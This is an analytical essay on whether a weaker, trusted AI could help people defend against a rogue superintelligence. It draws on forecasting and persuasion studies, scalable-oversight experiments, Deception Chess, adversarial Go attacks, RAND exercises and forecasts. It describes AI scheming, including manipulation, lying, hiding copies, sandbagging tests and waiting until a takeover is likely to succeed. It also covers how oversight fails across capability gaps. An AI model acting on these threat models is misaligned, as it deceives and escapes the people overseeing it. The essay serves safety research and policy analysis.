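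Narayanan and Kapoor think that few important tasks are like chess. Machines win at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which most real-world problems do not require. Many outcomes also depend partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, and skilled people may already be close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

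If both predictions are right, people advised by a modestly capable AI could anticipate a rogue AI's actions about as well as it could anticipate theirs, and the rogue AI could not simply talk a government into surrendering.

Kokotajlo's group replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), agreeing that forecasting has a limit but seeing no reason for it to be at the human level, since evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts. The apparent limit has also moved before. In 1980, professional pundits seemed to be the best forecasters. Researchers then found "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and later learned to combine many people's forecasts into better ones. The group concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields.

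The ceiling can be well above human level and still help the defenders, as long as the second-best AI has reached it. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much cleverer at everything else. Likewise, if both AIs have reached a ceiling in forecasting, the rogue AI's extra ability gives it no advantage there.

### Forecasting in 2026

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July. On questions taken from prediction platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

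That comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute adjusts statistically. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own organisation, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that some of the questions meant to test judgement about real-world events, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered with a sports database.

A live contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

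De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament that August. A year earlier he had thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The forecasting prediction has therefore survived so far, but only narrowly, because AI closed almost the whole gap in about a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, progress should now level off, whereas the AI Futures Project would expect the bots to pull ahead. The change between spring and summer was too small to support either view.

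Parity helps defenders, because a government that could not hire a team of superforecasters could consult an AI that is about as good. But consulting more AIs does not always help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the best ten did. These contests also ask about public events, and the actions of an AI that is hiding its plans may be much harder to forecast.

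### Persuasion in 2026

AI has done better at persuasion, at least in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AIs and people argued for British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AIs raised it by about 13. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

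The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Even after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the debaters trailed by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than these coached debaters.

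As a precaution, officials who receive conflicting advice could limit each AI to one page and take a day to read both pages. That would remove much of the advantage an AI gains by producing more arguments than anyone can check, but it would also leave an honest adviser less room for evidence. It would work only if the rogue AI had no other way to reach the officials or the people around them.

The study does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, because people risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. In its final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. But Linch notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Forethought, 2026) that the donations were fractions of a pound. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a test in which people could give a £20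 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

Even if their prediction is correct, it may offer little protection. A rogue AI does not have to ask people to act against what they see as their interests. The committee in *AI 2027* votes to keep using Agent-4 during a race with China, and its members could easily think that this serves their country. Convincing them of that is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested than to persuading people to knowingly hurt themselves.

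A rogue AI could also lie. Linch describes a covert experiment in which Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts invented personal histories and ranked in the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed minds. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. An honest adviser can use only persuasion, so it might lose an argument to an equally capable AI that lies.

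Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of the effect outside experiments, although every political campaign has access to the technology. Linch puts AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, between that of the median person and the median professional.

One possible reason is that few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. That would matter less for an AI whose targets already consult it at work. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The second-best AI can reach them the same way if they use more than one company's model.

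### Can a weaker judge assess a stronger AI?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of more capable AIs by people or weaker AIs. One method is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that exposing a false argument is easier than finding the truth alone. Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024) found in experiments that debate between stronger AIs can make a weaker judge more accurate.

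Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the size of the gap affects oversight. They used Elo ratings, as in chess. If the weaker player is *d* points behind, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. At a gap of 400, the odds are 10 to 1, so the weaker player wins one game in eleven, or 9%. At 200 points it wins 24%, and at 800 only 1%. (In chess, a draw counts as half a win.)

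Engels and colleagues gave each model a general rating based on users' votes in Chatbot Arena. They had models play four games against each other and rated each model separately as the overseer and as the AI being overseen. Comparing these ratings with the general ones showed how much greater general ability helps each side. They used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen AI's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

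| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge in the debate game would be right half the time by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never works in the other games, so the result for debate looks much better than the others. Three of the figures are close to the 9% from the Elo formula, but a 400-point gap in general ability does not necessarily mean an equal gap in skill at a particular game.

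The estimates also allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Three stages that each have an 80% chance of success would all succeed only 51% of the time. People might use the second-best AI as one stage in such a chain if they had checked it before the emergency.

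On the Arena scale, a gap of 400 points means that users would prefer the stronger model's answer in about ten out of eleven comparisons. The leading companies' public models are probably much closer than that, so these success rates are more relevant to a rogue AI that is far more capable than its competitors. The rates are also rough, because the researchers tested only single stages and calculated the rest. The models were deceptive because the researchers prompted them to be, and many of the flaws hidden in the programs would have been obvious to a person.

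The differences between the games may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate, greater general ability made models better judges but did not make debaters better at winning over a judge. In Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Defenders should therefore look for checks that become more reliable as the checker improves but not much easier to defeat as the rogue AI improves.

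The debate result does not directly apply to a weaker AI advising people against a rogue one. In each test, the same model argued both sides before a judge, so the honest debater was as capable as the dishonest one. A rogue AI would be more capable than the adviser arguing against it. Engels and colleagues also warn that the two debaters might collude.

### Deception Chess

*Deception Chess*, a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, came closer to the situation of a confused official with several expert advisers. A weak player faced a stronger computer with advice from three better players. One adviser wanted the weak player to win, and the other two secretly wanted the weak player to lose.

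In the first game, the organiser estimated the US chess federation rating of the player, Alex, at roughly 800 to 900 and the computer's at 1200 to 1300. With a gap of about 400 points, Alex's expected score would be 9% if he played without advice. Alex won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. This is encouraging because it means people may be able to use good advice without knowing whom to trust.

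The result also depended a lot on luck. The honest adviser recommended a move that would have been a serious mistake, and a dishonest adviser talked Alex out of it by inventing a worry that turned out to be correct. Later the honest adviser suggested a sacrifice that would have simplified the game into an easy win, but it looked suspicious and the others rejected it. He wondered afterwards whether he should have held back good moves that looked suspicious. A defending AI could also have to choose between giving its best advice and giving advice that people will believe.

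The second game went worse. The player was a beginner, the advisers were much stronger than him, and time was short. The honest adviser insisted that one capture would be a terrible blunder, but the beginner made it anyway and lost. He said afterwards that he had been sure one of the dishonest advisers was lying. Because the skill gap was so large, the advisers could not discuss more than a move or two ahead, so they relied on general principles, which sounded plausible whether the adviser was honest or not.

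Two games are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the organiser never ran a third. The computer also played badly in the first game, which gave the liars less time to do damage. Still, the difference between the games suggests that people need enough expertise and time to follow an honest adviser's reasons.

### Would the tools exist in time?

Vitalik wants decision-makers to have AIs that can warn them about superhuman persuasion. Kokotajlo doubts anyone could supply such AIs in time. In *AI 2027*, the only close rival to OpenBrain's AI is DeepCent's, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese adviser even if it were aligned. Academics or small companies might discover how to align a human-level AI in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's AI could be using regulation and distractions to hold them back.

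Eli Lifland, another member of Kokotajlo's group, replied that it may matter more whether people can learn to test alignment by then. With a reliable test, they would know which adviser to believe. He thought a superintelligence could probably keep people from discovering such a test, but an AI only somewhat above human level might find this difficult.

Part of Kokotajlo's objection has weakened since he made it in July 2025, because several companies now have models close to the best. It is still unclear whether any of those models would be trustworthy.

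Yudkowsky objected that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions chatbots encouraged. His objection applies even if a trustworthy AI exists. In the same discussion, he pointed out that even after the Covid pandemic, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defences before the next disaster.

Counterexamples include Project Glasswing and a Taiwanese app Vitalik mentions, which checks messages for rumours and scams on the user's own phone. One difference may be whether people know they need protection. Software companies expect attacks and will pay to prevent them, whereas someone with a delusion is unlikely to look for an app that contradicts it. Similarly, a government that already trusts the leading AI sees no reason to buy a tool for checking it.

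### How much should people delegate?

People might believe a warning and still respond too slowly. If the defending AI proposed 10,000 security measures a day and a person spent five minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take 833 hours a day, enough to occupy about 104 people working eight-hour days. The rogue AI would not have to wait for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that when a human must approve every action, usually either the human starts approving actions without properly checking them or the system loses to a less careful competitor.

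The alternative is to let the defending AI act alone. It could then respond as fast as the attack unfolded, but people would have given it control of the power grids, networks or weapons that a rogue AI would try to seize. If they had misjudged its loyalty, it could take over without having to fight for those systems.

There are options in between. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards from other fields: giving each system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and using circuit breakers that automatically stop a process when it crosses a safety limit. Stock markets adopted such circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. A defending AI might be allowed to disconnect a computer or cancel a password immediately, because people can easily undo that, but need permission to cut off a city's electricity or attack a foreign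 data centre. Even the number of reversible actions needs a limit, because a rogue AI could otherwise trick the defence into disconnecting a whole hospital.

AI Futures Project agrees such controls are valuable while AIs are close to human level, mainly because they give people more time. It doubts they would work against a superintelligence. Ordinary computer security, similarly, stops most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency, so spy agencies also try to make sure their staff are loyal. People would have to do the same with the defending AI, because the more power they gave it, the less their other controls would protect them from it.

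The two camps also disagree about how quickly people will give AI any authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that individuals often don't wait for their institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Slow adoption would delay the defences, but it would also keep a rogue AI out of important systems. Informal use spreads advice quickly without giving anyone the authority to act on it. For example, an engineer might learn from an AI that a power station was at risk but still need three people's approval to disconnect it.

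Governments could settle some of this beforehand by deciding which actions the defending AI may take in an emergency, who can stop it and when its powers expire. The expiry date would be the hardest to keep to, because a rogue AI might leave copies of itself on hidden computers. As long as people suspected that it had, governments would have a reason to extend the emergency.

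## What can be learned before any superhuman AI exists?

Nobody can yet test a defence against a broadly superhuman AI, so predictions have to be based on substitutes. The tests of AI hackers against AI defenders and of weak judges supervising stronger models all involve AIs well short of superintelligence. Machines are already far better than people at some board games, but their advantage is limited to the game. Exercises and forecasts can cover the whole problem, but they rely on people's guesses about what a superintelligence could do.

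### How much skill is a rook worth?

In handicap chess, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. The results show how much extra material makes up for a gap in skill. The developers of the open-source chess program Leela have trained versions of it specifically for these games. People who own most of the world's factories and data centres but have the weaker AI would face a similar question about whether their extra resources make up for that weakness.

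According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), a version of the chess program fine-tuned for odds games started a knight down against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost only two of 18 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers games in which the program started without a rook.

| Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Minutes per player, plus a few seconds a move | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
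|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 17 players, the best an international master | 90 | 18, 8, 5 |

The estimate that AlphaZero would play at a rating of about 1,500 without its queen now looks much too low, at least for fast games. Leela's developers find that a person needs nearly the strength of an international master, around 2,400, to break even in blitz against Leela when it plays without its queen.

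Extra time helps people a lot. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in the fast games and 2,321 in the slow ones. It moved quickly in both, so most of the difference probably comes from people playing better with more time to think. With an extra knight, the grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six and drew four of his ten three-minute games, but won one and drew three of the other four, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Leela wins by making positions so complicated that people eventually overlook something. In the 90-minute rook games, nobody beat it without playing at 97% accuracy or higher, as measured by another chess program. If this carries over to a real conflict, slowing events down would help the weaker side a lot.

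Practice also helps, but nobody will have practised against a rogue superintelligence. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for beating a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the time limits on offer, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead. He had a losing record on his first day but finished 20 to 14, and said that many earlier games against a similar version had helped.

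None of these players had a computer to help them. Leela starts from a lost position and wins only because people make mistakes. A second chess program slightly weaker than Leela would make far fewer mistakes, so with an extra rook it should win almost every time. A large material advantage in chess is therefore often not enough for people playing alone, but it would be enough if they followed the second-best program's advice.

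A real conflict could be harder for the defenders than chess, because chess leaves out surprise and persuasion. It could also be easier, because a rogue AI might get only one attempt at a takeover and could not rehearse it against real governments, whereas Leela's handicap versions had played over a million games by December 2025. People can also do things that chess forbids, such as adding pieces during the game or switching off the opponent.

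### A weak program that beats a strong one

In Go, a much weaker program has beaten a superhuman one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

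Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trap to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original attacker. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against the May 2024 version, it won 56% of games with a variant of the same trap. They also found an unrelated trick, in which an earlier repaired version needlessly gives away two stones.

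Their second repair was nine rounds of training in which one program looked for new attacks and the other learned to resist them. The defender could beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of their games. Finally, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. *Beyond the Board*, by the same researchers, reports that attacks on repaired versions were harder to find than attacks on the original. The repairs therefore helped, but each new attack needed only one remaining weakness.

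This is encouraging for defenders, because it means the second-best AI might beat a rogue AI without being better overall. But the Go attackers could check what move KataGo's network would choose in any position, as often as they liked, and KataGo did not change while they practised. To get similar access, defenders would probably need a captured copy of the rogue AI, which would be dangerous to run, and the original might have changed by the time they found a weakness.

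The rogue AI could use the same method against the defenders. If they relied on an open-weight model, it could download the model and practise attacking it in private. Keeping the model secret would help but might not fully protect them, since the original attack on KataGo also beat some programs it had never trained against.

Defense is in some ways easy in Go, because the attacker can only place a stone or pass. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect defense to be even harder in open-ended tasks. But KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself and cannot read about its own defeats. People easily learn to avoid the trap once someone explains it, and a superintelligence with general knowledge might too.

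### What happens when people act out the crisis?

Exercises include much of what board games leave out, such as officials who disagree and decide with partial information. In one exercise in Washington, AI experts and people with senior government experience played through a version of *AI 2027*. The AI went rogue so obviously that the players agreed to shut down AI everywhere and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with it, and at the end most of them agreed that they had lost.

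They counted the game as a loss without playing out the rest of the war, because they judged that the hidden AI would probably find some way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people. That judgment assumes a superintelligence could run on a few ordinary computers and still think fast enough to matter. If the umpire had ruled that a superintelligence needed a large data centre, the same decisions might have won the game.

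The dilemma in the exercise is still real. The AI researcher David Krueger argues that once a rogue AI is loose, people cannot stop it from improving itself or taking over unless they track down or contain every copy. A shutdown that misses one copy could therefore leave people worse off, with the rogue AI running and the second-best AI switched off. Governments could keep a few trusted AIs running on isolated computers, but they would have to choose those AIs before the emergency and be right about their loyalty.

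In another exercise of this kind, one AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead for part of the game. In another phase, the public had access to the leading models. One player thought the public's AIs had made little difference but might have mattered if there had been a pause. The Washington players had a pause but no other AIs. The two games had different rules, so they cannot show which policy is better, but an organiser could run the same scenario with and without the second-best AI.

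RAND has published more detail about its exercises in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which describes four runs of one two-hour scenario. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials, acted as the president's national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that rogue AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

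The players' biggest problem in the first half was not knowing who had attacked them. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. But if the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to stop it from spreading, and they could not do both. A rogue AI could therefore gain time by leaving false evidence, without defeating anyone, and an independent AI that could identify the attacker would be valuable even if it could not fight.

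By the second half, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The organisers had largely decided this in advance by writing a scenario in which the AI had already spread everywhere, so the players' requests are better evidence than their pessimism. The players wanted backups for essential services, secure communications, a direct line to China about rogue AI, and a way to switch off specific systems rather than all of them. In every run, some also argued that people would probably need AI to defend against AI cyberattacks, and wanted plans for developing it quickly in a crisis.

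Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to find out what decision-makers would need to know, a more modest aim than predicting who would win. They plan to rerun the scenario with changes, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly. Changing one assumption at a time would show which ones the result depends on, but not whether they are true.

### Could people hunt down a rogue AI that had spread?

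*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do quickly and alone if the situation in RAND's second half were real.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, ordinary buildings would weaken the pulses, and nobody knows how much equipment would survive. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

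Another option is to shut down the internet. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in US territory. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could store the addresses. Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are more than a thousand exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones. Neither step would delete the AI, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

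The remaining option is to use other AIs. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin", programs that would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunter/killer AI is the most aggressive form of defending AI, and it makes the problem of delegation worse because it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to keep up. But it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

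Vermeer thinks these AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so it is essential to prevent that situation. His study covers only the latest and worst stage and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, which argues that people can design practical safeguards to protect essential infrastructure from a superintelligence.

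### What forecasters agree and disagree about

Forecasters can consider the whole problem, but they have never seen anything like it happen. The joint article in Asterisk is useful because its authors began from opposite positions. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* gave the years by which they thought it had a 50% chance of existing.

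| Forecaster | Estimate in April 2025 | Estimate in the joint article later that year |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three estimates moved back by two to four years within a few months, which suggests that the evidence constrained the dates only loosely. The three forecasters also work together, so their estimates are not independent. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date. They doubt that anyone will build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world.

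Three of the article's authors attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they looked for near-term predictions that they strongly disagreed about and found none. Both camps expected AIs to do very well on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought AIs might still fail to book a flight in 2029. They also expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That last shared forecast already looks like an underestimate, since AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026.

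If the two camps expect the same things for several years, those years will provide little evidence about which is right. They disagree most about what happens once AI can do AI research without people, and by then there may be little time to use the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. AI's share of research work is therefore a better sign to watch than benchmark scores.

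Forecasters could give probabilities for how many months after the first company a second would reach strong AGI, whether the second company's AI would be loyal, and whether a government would act on that AI's warning. These questions would be more useful than asking for the date of strong AGI, which also leaves out most of what matters for the second-best AI. A survey could compare the answers of AI researchers, security experts and people with good forecasting records.

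### When a trend stops being a guide

Researchers can also measure today's models and assume that the trends will continue. This works best for abilities that grow gradually and that AIs have no reason to hide. It may work less well for loyalty, because a misaligned AI has a reason to behave well until it can win.

Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued obedience at 20. It will attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. Three successive models with these values that put their chances at 1%, 5% and 15% would all behave well, just as aligned models would. Extrapolating from their behavior, we would expect the next model to behave well too, but if it puts its chance at 30%, it will attempt a takeover.

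More testing does not solve this. If an AI makes no escape attempt in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it would try in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations. But a real chance to take control of the world's data centres is not a similar situation, especially if the AI can tell it from a test. The second-best AI may likewise have been a loyal adviser for years because it had no chance of winning, so it might not stay loyal once people put it in charge of the defence.

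An AI could also hide what it can do. If it expects people to restrict any model that is very good at hacking, it might fail hacking tests on purpose. If the best AI did this and the second-best didn't, tests would understate the gap between them, and people would be overconfident in their defence. Developers can offer rewards for high scores or retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, but they cannot easily be sure they have found them all.

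However, a misaligned AI that faced replacement might gamble on acting early instead of waiting, as Ord argues. Failed attempts by weaker AIs would warn people and give them evidence that they couldn't get from any exercise. But if developers simply trained their models not to repeat those attempts, they might fix each known weakness without finding the next, as KataGo's developer did.

### How to combine the evidence

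A careful forecaster would use the relevant evidence to estimate the probability of each of the five conditions for a successful defence, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all five hold. For example, handicap chess and the cybersecurity experiments provide some evidence on whether defence is feasible at a given capability gap, and the crisis exercises provide some on whether people would act on advice.

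The conditions also depend on each other. Very fast AI progress would widen the gap, leave less time to build defences and put more pressure on companies to skimp on alignment. One way to allow for this is to make separate estimates for slow and fast progress. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Condition | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is small enough | 90% | 40% |
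| Defence is feasible at that gap | 80% | 60% |
| People deploy it in time | 80% | 30% |
| The defending AI is loyal | 80% | 60% |
| People act on its help | 80% | 50% |
| **All five hold** | **37%** | **2%** |

If slow and fast progress are equally likely, the overall chance of success is about 20%. Averaging the two columns first, which gives 65% for the first condition, 70% for the second and so on, and then multiplying the averages gives only 11%. The conditions tend to hold or fail together, so treating them as independent understates the chance of success.

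None of these results measures the chance that humanity survives, because people might stop a rogue AI without help from another AI, or the rogue AI might make a mistake or accept a deal. Long lists of conditions can also make any outcome look improbable, particularly if success in one place can make up for failure in another. For example, starting early with a weaker AI could make up for a wide gap later.

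The result depends heavily on the speed of progress. If "fast" means more than three years of AI progress within one year, which Davidson and Houlden thought 60% likely, the overall chance of a successful defence is 16%. If it means more than ten years, which they thought 20% likely, the chance is 30%, but both columns would then describe faster worlds, so the estimates in them should be lower.

The table also shows how much improving one condition would help. If the defending AI were certain to be loyal, the chance of success would rise from 37% to 46% with slow progress. With fast progress, it would rise only from 2% to 4%, because the other four conditions would still be likely to fail.
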